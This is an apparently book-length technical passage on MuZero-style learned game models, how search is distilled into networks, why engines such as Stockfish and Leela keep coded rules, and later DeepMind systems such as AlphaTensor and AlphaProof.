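Gomoku's rules are simple, which makes it easy to check whether MuZero's hidden states represent legal positions. Players take turns placing stones on empty points, and the first to get five in a row wins. Guei and colleagues decoded the hidden states in one of MuZero's search trees and found positions that the rules don't allow. In one, a player had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, White had completed a row of five after Black had already won.

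The second mistake did no harm because the value still favoured Black, which is what MuZero's training on finished games is meant to produce. In a larger test on 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end and then became less reliable. The search therefore doesn't need a model that can detect the end of the game, as long as it doesn't continue too far beyond it.

Guei and colleagues write that the board-game models "effectively" learn the rules, because the decoded positions closely matched the real games, even when the model started from the first move and received no further observations. This is strong evidence, but only for sequences from real games, where every move is legal. The rules also determine what happens after unusual moves and which moves are impossible, and the model's predictions about these are less accurate or unclear. More precisely, MuZero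 learned to predict the consequences of the moves it usually considers.

### Do the findings apply to full-sized Go?

DeepMind's Go result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' findings, since MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero even in searches a hundred times as long as those in training.

One reason may be that a much longer search isn't necessarily much deeper. In the board games Guei and colleagues studied, the average search depth was about 15 moves with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. Running 25 times as many simulations therefore only about doubled the depth, because many of the extra simulations explored other moves instead.

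DeepMind's search also used the learned policy and the value network. When He and colleagues removed both, they got their worst results. In full-sized Go, the policy would have kept the search close to the kind of play in the training games, where, by their explanation, the model should work well.

The measure of error also differs, because Jinke He and colleagues added up predicted rewards, whereas MuZero's search in board games relies on predicted values. A small mistake about the board may not change who is winning, but a small mistake about the pole's angle in Cart Pole can change when the points stop.

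DeepMind's Go network was also far larger than the Cart Pole models He and colleagues trained, and it learned from about 2 billion examples, 160 times as many as each of those models. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because Guei and colleagues' Go and Gomoku programs still improved with much longer searches, despite having small networks and using only 16 simulations per move in training. Two of their three Atari programs, which had networks of similar size, got worse. The difference may come from the simpler images in board games, as they suggest, or from the greater benefit of looking ahead.

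Of these findings, the model's weakness on unfamiliar play seems the most likely to carry over to full-sized Go, because that weakness comes from what the training games contain. The ring attacks exposed a similar weakness in KataGo, even though its search used the exact rules. MuZero would also have to predict the capture of the ring, using a model that was probably trained on few similar positions.

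DeepMind's comparison with AlphaZero couldn't reveal this kind of weakness, because both programs had learned from self-play and neither played to reach unusual positions. None of these studies repeated He and colleagues' test on full-sized Go. Researchers could run it by playing the same unlikely moves in a program that applies the rules of Go and in the learned model, then comparing MuZero's value for the real position with its value for the predicted one.

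## How much of the search moved into the network

MuZero replaced the game rules inside its search with a learned network, but the search procedure is still ordinary code that selects a path through the tree, adds a leaf and updates the statistics. None of DeepMind's programs learned that procedure. However, training copies the search's results into the policy network, so a program keeps some of the benefit even when it plays without searching.

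### Learning from search results

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero do this when they train the policy on the search's visit shares. If a search finds that a move with a low probability captures a large group, training raises the network's probability for that move and usually for similar moves in similar positions, because the same weights produce all these probabilities. In a later game, the network may give such a move a high probability in one pass, where the program previously needed a search to find it.

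Distillation would be complete if the search always chose the move the network already ranked highest. The program would then be equally strong with and without search, so the difference in strength measures what the network hasn't learned from the search.

Some difference is likely to remain, because the network does the same amount of computation for every position and must use the same weights for all of them. A search works only on the current position and can follow the line of play that decides it.

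### The gap in Go

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in the same tournament as the full program. The raw network, which played without search, was rated 3,055. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, was rated 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

The raw network was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the full program that beat Fan Hui, which means it would win about 37% of games between them. The 2016 policy network had a rating of 1,517 without search, though in a different tournament. Changes to the network and its training had therefore added roughly 1,500 points to playing strength without search, and search added another 2,130.

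The tournament version of AlphaGo Zero probably ran about 10,000 simulations in five seconds, judging by the speed of the training searches, which used a network half as deep. Going from one simulation to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, so the average gain was 160 Elo points per doubling.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) directly measured the effect of doubling the number of simulations per move. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. It learned from about 20 million self-play games, and an early version won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 players. Tian and colleagues had the final network play itself with one side running twice as many simulations per move, and repeated this for searches of 800 to 25,600 simulations.

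White won 80–90% of games when it had the larger search, a gain of about 250 to 400 Elo points. Black gained only 35 to 200 points, and this gain almost disappeared in the longest searches. Tian and colleagues suggest that the 7.5 points White receives for moving second may be a significant obstacle for Black. If White wins with perfect play under this rule, no amount of search can help Black against a good enough opponent.

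Doubling the search still added about 200 points when Tian and colleagues played the final network against the earlier version instead of against itself. Playing a network against itself could exaggerate the gain, because the larger search covers every line that the smaller one examines.

Ladders are an example of knowledge that is hard for a network to absorb. Tian and colleagues tested the network on 100 ladder positions throughout training, and its error rate fluctuated but never reached zero. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but the program still made mistakes. The researchers suspect that this type of network is poorly suited to ladders and memorises particular cases. Memorisation is unreliable here because two nearly identical positions may need opposite answers.

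### How little search Atari needs

Schrittwieser and colleagues take MuZero's good Atari scores with a single simulation as a sign that the policy had learned to internalise the benefits of search. They also tested one network for *Ms. Pac-Man* and one for Go throughout training, using searches of different sizes. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, search performed steadily better than the raw network. In Go, longer searches gave a much larger advantage, which also lasted throughout training.

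MuZero uses search to provide training targets for the policy, to pick moves in training games, and to pick moves when the finished program plays. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by training versions of MuZero that used a full search for only some of them. They trained each version ten times on each of eight tasks. They scaled the results so that 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

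| Full search for training targets | Full search for moves in training | Search for moves in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The versions that did not use full search to produce training targets looked one step ahead instead. Most of the gain came from using search in training, because it gave the policy better targets and because better moves led to more useful training games. A program trained with search kept about 90% of its score when it stopped searching.

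The median hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | With search in play | Without search in play | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* (Atari) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100% |
| Minipacman, a toy version of *Ms. Pac-Man* | 310 | 300 | 97% |
| Cheetah, making a simulated animal run | 886 | 840 | 95% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* (Atari) | 45,347 | 41,959 | 93% |
| Sokoban, pushing boxes onto targets | 97% solved | 85% solved | 88% |
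| Humanoid, making a simulated person stand | 788 | 692 | 88% |
| 9 × 9 Go against Pachi | 72% won | 40% won | 56% |
| Acrobot, balancing a double pendulum | 620 | 203 | 33% |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search in play. Sokoban arguably belongs with them. Without search in play, the program kept 88% of its Sokoban score, but the share of puzzles it failed to solve rose from 3% to 15%, and a single wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

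In Go, the drop from 72% to 40% equals about 235 Elo points, far less than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130. The two figures don't conflict, because this was a small program that played on a small board and searched with only 150 simulations.

### Training with small searches

A policy can learn from shallow searches. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of two moves during training, the policy still reached a reasonable level in Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go, although deeper trees did better in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

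The number of simulations mattered more, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* even two per move were enough to learn well. Visit shares are a poor training target at that size, since a move can have only 0%, 50% or 100% of the visits. For these tests, Hamrick and colleagues used a target that adjusts the network's own probabilities according to the values from the search:

*π(a)* is proportional to *p(a) · exp(Q(a) / 0.1)*

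Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search visits each once and finds values of 0.5 and 0.6. The formula gives weights of 0.6 × *e*⁵ = 89 and 0.4 × *e*⁶ = 161, so the targets are 36% and 64%. Targets based on visit shares would be 50% each, which reflect neither the network's probabilities nor the difference in value.

### When more search doesn't help

Hamrick and colleagues also tried larger searches with the finished networks on every task except Go. With 625 simulations per move, scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual 10 to 50 simulations. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator gave a median gain of only about two points.

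The original MuZero paper didn't compare search using the learned model with search using the real simulator, but this work does so for two Atari games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the real simulator, while larger searches with the learned model brought no clear gain. Errors in the model are the obvious explanation, but the simulator also had an unfair advantage because it tracks facts that the program can't tell from its few screen images, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In *Hero*, larger searches didn't clearly help with either the simulator or the learned model. So model error may explain why search helps so little in some Atari games, but not in all of them.

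The search also depends on what the policy has learned. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Scores collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible moves once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than playing the policy's preferred move without search. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value network, which seems to be less accurate for moves that the policy rarely plays.

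Search also did not make up for missing experience. Minipacman programs trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes scored higher on a different type of maze when they searched with the real simulator, but their scores levelled off far below those of a program that had trained on the new type.

### Exchanging training for search

If training can put the benefits of search into a network, a program with more training should need less search to reach the same strength. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

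Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. All the networks trained with searches of 64 positions. Jones then tested them on the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

Ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much in play. The exchange continued down to a search of a single position, which is the raw network. For example, suppose a program needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training it needs 225 / 15 = 15, and with a hundred times the training it needs only one. In general, replacing a search of *n* positions takes about *n* to the power 0.85 times as much training:

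| Positions searched per move | Extra training needed to replace them |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10 times |
| 64 | 34 times |
| 225 | 100 times |
| 512 | 200 times |

These conversions assume that every evaluation takes the same amount of compute. If the extra training goes into a larger network, each evaluation takes more compute, and the program has to cut its search further to save the same amount.

Whether extra training is worth the search it saves depends on how many moves the program will play. One network that could play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board needs about 500,000 arithmetic operations per evaluation, so a 64-position search takes 32 million. Suppose training took 10^16 operations. Ten times the training would take another 9 × 10^16 and save about 30 million operations per move, so the program would have to play about 3 billion moves to make up for the extra training.

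Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. On reflection, Jones suggests that the two differ because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

The rate at which training replaces search in 9 × 9 Hex may not apply to harder games, because the board is small enough for the best networks to play about as well as a perfect program. If the rate did hold for full-sized Go, AlphaGo Zero's raw network would need about 2,500 times as much training to replace a search of 10,000 simulations.

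### Chess without search

A network can also learn from a search program that doesn't use it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate the chess program Stockfish 16. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess server, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

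The largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It receives a position and a possible move as text, and predicts the player's chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The program still needs the rules to list the legal moves, but it never computes the positions they lead to.

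On Lichess, the program had a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Memorisation can't account for its strength, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament and a test on 10,000 chess puzzles. The other programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method:

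| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
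| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

On the puzzles, the transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search, but it was 171 points weaker in the tournament. It was also 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, so it would win about 9% of games between them. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, even compared with using their value networks alone.

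The comparison is imperfect, as Ruoss and colleagues stress, because the programs differ in their training and in the information they receive. Playing without search also may not save much computation. In a typical position with 30 legal moves, the transformer program runs its 270-million-parameter network 30 times, while AlphaZero runs a 27.6-million-parameter network about 400 times. Multiplying parameters by runs gives 8 billion for the transformer and 11 billion for AlphaZero. By this crude measure, AlphaZero's search uses only about a third more computation.

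Making the transformer larger brought diminishing returns. Increasing it from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but then doubling it to 270 million added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the rest of the gap may take a different network design or better training, rather than just more scale.

One known weakness is that the network's input describes the current position but leaves out most of the game's history. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't detect when a move would cause this, so the program needs a separate workaround.

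The training data also count every forced checkmate that Stockfish finds as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it takes. A checkmate in two moves has the same target as one in ten, so the network can't learn from that target to prefer the faster win. A search that reaches the checkmate doesn't have this problem, because it has found the moves that lead there.

### Newer chess networks

Leela's developers have since moved to transformers too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their network CF-240M and shows how it handles a few difficult positions. In one, it finds the only drawing move, which sets up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Fortresses are hard for search because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves for longer than the search can follow. A network that recognises the pattern doesn't have to follow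 those moves, so search isn't always the better way to judge a distant outcome. But a few chosen positions can't establish how often this happens.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, another Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy alone. It also reports that BT4, using one pass of the network per move, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. That match is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because grandmasters are usually rated about 2,500 or higher.

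Playing strength doesn't show how such a network chooses its moves. It could be recognising patterns, or some of its layers could be computing likely replies. Even if BT4 does look ahead in this way, its 15 layers limit it to a fixed number of steps on each position, while a search can continue for as long as the program has time.

Language models could avoid that limit by writing out possible moves and replies before choosing one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3 as the best at chess based on a 2025 tournament, so its assessment may not hold for newer models.

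The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites a computer chess rating list from April 2026 on which Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 and Leela 3,444. Leela's networks may be good enough to play grandmasters without search, but Leela needs search to compete with Stockfish.

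## Where the exact rules were kept

MuZero searches without the rules of the game, but it doesn't train without them. For each job in DeepMind's four programs, this table shows whether handwritten code or a trained network did the work:

| Job | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring leaves | Half learned, half rollouts | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Proposing moves | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
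| Next position in the tree | Coded | Coded | Coded | Learned |
| Legal moves in the tree | Coded | Coded | Coded | Learned |
| End of the game in the tree | Coded | Coded | Coded | Learned |
| Legal moves at the root | Coded | Coded | Coded | Coded |
| Running the training games | Coded | Coded | Coded | Coded |
| Scoring the training games | Coded | Coded | Coded | Coded |

The table is slightly simplified. AlphaGo's rollouts used coded rules but chose moves with learned pattern weights, and AlphaGo Zero resigned many training games based on its own estimates. But in all four programs, code listed the legal moves in the real position, updated the real board and scored every game played to the end.

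### The rules as MuZero's teacher

In a training game, MuZero gets the current position and the legal moves from a program that implements the rules. It searches with its learned model and picks a move. The program then updates the board and, at the end of the game, returns the result. For Atari, the emulator does this job, returning the next screen and any points.

The network also learns which moves are legal from the list of legal moves at the root. An untrained network gives illegal moves about as much probability as legal ones, so the first searches probably spend much of their time on illegal sequences of moves below the root. But the list ensures that even the first games contain only legal moves, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games.

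DeepMind also built some knowledge of the rules into the data format. In chess, the dynamics function receives each move as eight grids, which mark the starting square, the target square and the type of promotion, if any. Shogi moves take 11 grids because a player can also return a captured piece to the board, and seven of the grids mark that piece's type. The format therefore included these moves from the start, and MuZero had to learn only their effects.

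With the rules, DeepMind could generate as many games as its computers could play. For each board game, it used 1,000 TPUs to play training games and 16 to train the network. By default, MuZero drew an average of 0.1 training examples from each recorded state, so about nine in ten states were never the start of an example. MuZero Reanalyze, which had to learn from much less play, drew two per state.

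Silver and colleagues argue for avoiding human examples because expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and may limit how good a program can become. Self-play removes that limit, but it needs a way to determine which moves are legal and who won.

The simulator that runs the training games also has to be accurate. If a learned model ran them and got 99.9% of moves right, the chance of a 150-move game with no mistakes would be 0.999^150, or about 86%, so about one game in seven would contain a position that the rules don't allow. The network would then train on those games as if they were correct. For example, if the model wrongly let a surrounded group of stones survive, the policy would learn to rely on such groups, and no later game would correct it.

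In MuZero, a mistake of this kind loses real games. The search relies on a group of stones that the rules program then removes from the board, and training on the recorded result adjusts the model. This corrects the model only on positions that come up in play, which fits the finding that MuZero's models are weakest on moves it rarely makes.

### Stockfish: a learned evaluation and coded rules

Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat in 2017, adopted a neural network in August 2020, but only to score positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the network replaced a handwritten formula based on chess concepts. Its design, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from computer shogi. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, which looks for the best line for both sides and skips branches that can't affect the choice of move.

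The developers trained the network on millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had evaluated. They then tested the new version against the old formula in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. With eight threads and twice the time, the gain was 89 points over 40,000 games.

The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and it saves work because a typical move changes little on the board. Its first layer adds up contributions from the pieces. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the contribution for the old square and adds the one for the new square instead of recomputing the whole sum. This shortcut requires an exact record of which pieces moved and which disappeared, so the network depends on the coded rules for its speed.

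Stockfish's public source code keeps the rules separate from the network. The file `movegen.cpp` lists the moves, and `position.cpp` updates the board. Later versions kept this arrangement while replacing more of the handwritten evaluation formula, which Stockfish 16.1 removed completely in 2024.

Since then, the developers have given the network more information computed from the rules. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points over their predecessors, but both also changed the training and other parts of the program, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new inputs. DeepMind had done the opposite with AlphaGo Zero, which received only the stones on the board.

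Coded rules can have bugs. Stockfish 18 also fixed a rare problem involving threefold repetition, en passant and pins. En passant is a special pawn capture that is legal for only one turn. Two positions with the same pieces on the same squares may not count as a repetition if the capture is legal in only one of them. Its legality can depend on whether the capturing pawn is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing its king. A learned model would probably see few examples of this combination, but in code, one correction fixes the rule for every position.

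Code can also reject bad input. Stockfish 19 checks positions and commands more strictly than before, and when it finds an invalid one, it prints the reason and stops. But MuZero's network returns a value for any hidden state, including the ones in Gomoku that decoded to a stone on an occupied point.

### Leela Chess Zero and KataGo

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo both search with coded rules. When Leela's search reaches a new position, the function `GenerateLegalMoves` lists the legal moves. If there are none, the code records a checkmate if the king is under attack and a draw otherwise. It also detects draws by repetition and draws in which neither side has enough pieces left to win.

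Leela's self-play uses the same rules. By June 2025, volunteers' computers had played more than 2.5 billion games for the project, about 500 times as many as AlphaGo Zero's first run. Stockfish has also benefited from these games, because its developers used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate the hundreds of billions of positions in version 19's training data.

Leela and Stockfish can also look up endgames in a tablebase, a database that currently gives the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards through the rules from checkmates and other finished positions. A tablebase is therefore a coded value function for perfect play, though only for a tiny part of chess. Even strong programs can get these positions wrong. In 2019, Stockfish lost the final of a cup tournament to Leela after misplaying a seven-piece endgame that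 the tablebase gives as a draw.

KataGo uses the rules both to search and to prepare the network's input. Its developer, David Wu, lists the inputs in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo's code marks groups of stones with only one, two or three adjacent empty points left, since these are the closest to capture. It also marks areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. To find ladders, it plays out the forced sequence and records whether the capture succeeds, so the network receives the result of a small search as input.

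Wu estimated that without these inputs, KataGo would have needed about 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same strength. A network can still get strong without them, as AlphaGo Zero did. KataGo had them when it lost to the ring attacks, so they don't ensure good judgement about whole-board fights.

In recent tournaments, the top chess programs have all used coded rules. The best-known event is the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ends each season with a 100-game match called the superfinal. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives these recent results:

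| Season | Dates | Stockfish's opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | October 2024 – January 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 | June – September 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | January – April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Reckless is a newer program that, like Stockfish, combines a small network with alpha-beta search. Counting draws as half a point, Stockfish won the last match 59–41, a lead of about 63 Elo points.

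Leela won two superfinals against Stockfish, in 2019 and early 2020, while Stockfish still used its handwritten formula. Stockfish has won every season since. The first of those wins came shortly before Stockfish adopted the network, so the network can't have caused it.

No program with learned rules has reached a superfinal. This suggests that the developers of the strongest programs, who test almost any idea that might gain a few Elo points, haven't found a reason to replace their rules code. A program with learned rules might still be strong, since perhaps nobody has entered one with enough training.

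### What learned rules would cost

The likely reason is that the rules of chess take very little compute to run. To make a move, the code changes a few squares and updates facts such as castling rights, which takes perhaps a few hundred machine instructions.

The cost of MuZero's dynamics function can be worked out from the network's size. Each of its 16 residual blocks has two layers, and each layer combines 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring squares into 256 new ones. For one square, that takes

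3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications.

A 32-layer network does about 1.2 billion multiplications over the board's 64 squares to process one chess move, millions of times as much work as the code that applies the rules.

A program like Stockfish searches too many positions to replace the exact rules with a learned model. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. Running MuZero's dynamics function for each of them would take about 6 × 10^17 multiplications a second, enough to occupy roughly a thousand high-end AI chips, whereas Stockfish runs on ordinary processors. A smaller dynamics model would need less computation, but applying the exact rules takes only a few hundred instructions per position.

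The extra computation matters much less for AlphaZero and Leela, because they already run a large network on each new position. But replacing AlphaZero's rules code with a learned model would hardly make it faster, since that code accounts for a tiny share of the work. The learned model could also introduce errors.

MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go, which is the best argument for using a learned model even when a game's rules are known. The lead may come from building each hidden state on the analysis of the one before. If so, the benefit comes from reusing earlier computation, not from discarding the rules. A program could pass hidden states down the tree and still use code to track the real board, exclude illegal moves and score finished games.

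Coded rules are also easier to change. Stockfish plays Fischer Random Chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Its code needs only a different starting position and a more general castling rule to be exact for every arrangement. MuZero would probably need new training games before anyone could trust its predictions from unfamiliar starting positions.

All of this applies only where someone can write exact rules. DeepMind designed MuZero for problems where that isn't possible. Matching AlphaZero had little practical value for chess, but it was evidence that the method worked.

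### Exact checkers in DeepMind's later systems

After MuZero, DeepMind applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics and programming, where exact rules are also available. Three of the resulting systems use a learned network to propose steps and a conventional program to work out the result.

AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues described it in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. The saving grows for large matrices because a program can apply the method repeatedly to blocks of numbers.

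The researchers turned the search into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array representing the multiplication problem. On each move, the program chooses three lists of small integers, which together describe one multiplication, and subtracts their combined product from the array. If every entry reaches zero, the moves form a correct method, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications. In the 4 × 4 case, each list has 16 entries with five possible values, so there are 5^48, or about 4 × 10^33, ways to choose a move.

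AlphaTensor's network learned which moves to try and how many more moves a position was likely to need. The program used ordinary arithmetic to do the subtraction and check for zero. An approximate model would be a poor substitute, because an array that is only nearly zero means the method gives wrong answers. The researchers also used arithmetic to create solved examples. They chose random moves and added up their products to get a starting position with a known solution.

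For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded methods that ran quickly on a particular chip. The outside check there was each method's running time, measured on the chip itself.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, which writes short programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Each move adds one instruction. The system then runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs and gives the network the resulting contents of the processor's registers and memory. The network learns to predict which instruction to add next, whether the finished program will be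 correct, and how fast it will run.

AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers compared it with. Its program for five numbers used 42 instead of 46. Developers added its sorting routines to a widely used C++ library. Running a program on test inputs is usually a weaker check than AlphaTensor's arithmetic, because a program can pass every test and still fail on another input. But for small sorting problems it is practical to test every order, since three different numbers can arrive in only six.

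*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It writes its proofs in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks each step. A position in AlphaProof's search is the list of statements it still has to prove. A move is a line of Lean code, such as an instruction to split a statement into two cases. Lean either rejects the line or returns the statements that remain, and when none remain, the proof is complete. The network learned to suggest lines to try and to estimate how much work was left.

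A proof has to start from a statement to prove, so AlphaProof couldn't get its training problems from self-play as a Go program does. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations didn't match the original problem, but they were still useful for training because Lean can check a proof of any well-formed statement.

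At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Meanwhile, it kept training on variations of the problem, using Lean to check its attempts.

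Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the contest question, so a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians therefore translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

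## Learned simulators in engineering and physical prediction

No exact set of rules describes a robot's surroundings, and where engineers do have a simulator, it may be too slow to run hundreds of times before each decision. MuZero's approach could help in both cases, but the original program assumed that nothing happens by chance, that the possible actions are few enough to list, and that it can play as many games as it needs.

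### Chance events

In a game with dice, MuZero's deterministic model can learn the right average value one step ahead, but a search that looks further ahead can produce errors. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem to the recorded games.

Suppose a player can stay at home for 0.6 points or go into a forest. Half the time the forest contains a teddy bear, and hugging it scores 1. Otherwise it contains a grizzly, and the player runs away and scores 0. Going out is worth 0.5 on average, so the player should stay at home. But the player always looks before hugging, so every hug in the recorded games follows a teddy bear. A deterministic model trained on those games will value "go out, then hug" at 1, and a search that explores this sequence will choose the forest.

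In the paper's tests, MuZero still did surprisingly well in environments with chance events, partly because its policy network steers the search away from misleading branches that depend on unlikely events.

Stochastic MuZero corrects the model by splitting each turn into two steps. The first is the certain effect of the action, which leads to an "afterstate", such as the backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls. The second is the chance event, which leads to the next real state. The search tree has a separate kind of node for each step. At the first kind, the program picks an action with the usual selection formula. At the second, it draws a random outcome from probabilities the network has learned.

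The program has to learn what the chance events are. During training, an extra network assigns what happened next to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), a blog post on the method, reports that the trained model used 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go.

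In backgammon, the program outperformed the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong conventional program. It searched far fewer positions than the several million GNUbg examines per move. It matched ordinary MuZero in Go and did much better than it at 2048, a number puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. Schrittwieser says it also beat the best earlier 2048 programs, although those used the real simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that it averaged about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning methods, so the lead may be small.

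A program can also treat an opponent as a source of chance. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) treated the opponent in chess as part of the environment, so the program had to predict the opponent's reply instead of searching for the best one. A model that allowed for several possible outcomes significantly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of fixed records.

### Actions that can't be listed

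MuZero's search tree has a branch for every legal action. Go has at most 362 legal moves per turn, but a simulated body with 21 joints, each with only three settings, has 3^21 possible actions, or about 10 billion. Real joints can take any angle, so their actions can't all be listed.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at random and searches only among them. The draw usually favours actions to which the policy assigns high probability. If the search also gave these actions a bonus for their high probability, the policy's probabilities would count twice, so Sampled MuZero divides each action's weight by the probability of drawing it.

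*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* proves that searching over *K* sampled actions approaches the result of a full search as *K* grows, with a typical error proportional to 1/√*K*, as with rollouts. In Go, where a search over all moves was available for comparison, the program kept a high level of play while considering only a small fraction of them. The paper also applies the method to two sets of simulated control tasks. Sampling actions does not help the method handle chance events, because the model is still deterministic.

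### Learning from two hours of play

Researchers often use a benchmark called Atari 100k to test how much a program can learn from little experience. It allows 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. With so little data, MuZero's median score is about 23% of the human tester's.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, raised the median to 109% and the mean to 194% with a modified version of MuZero called EfficientZero. Their most important change was to compare the hidden state the model predicts after an action with the one the network computes from the real next screen. MuZero's loss does not include this comparison. Rewards and values may be enough to shape the model when there are billions of frames, but two hours of play contain few rewards, while every frame provides a next screen to learn from.

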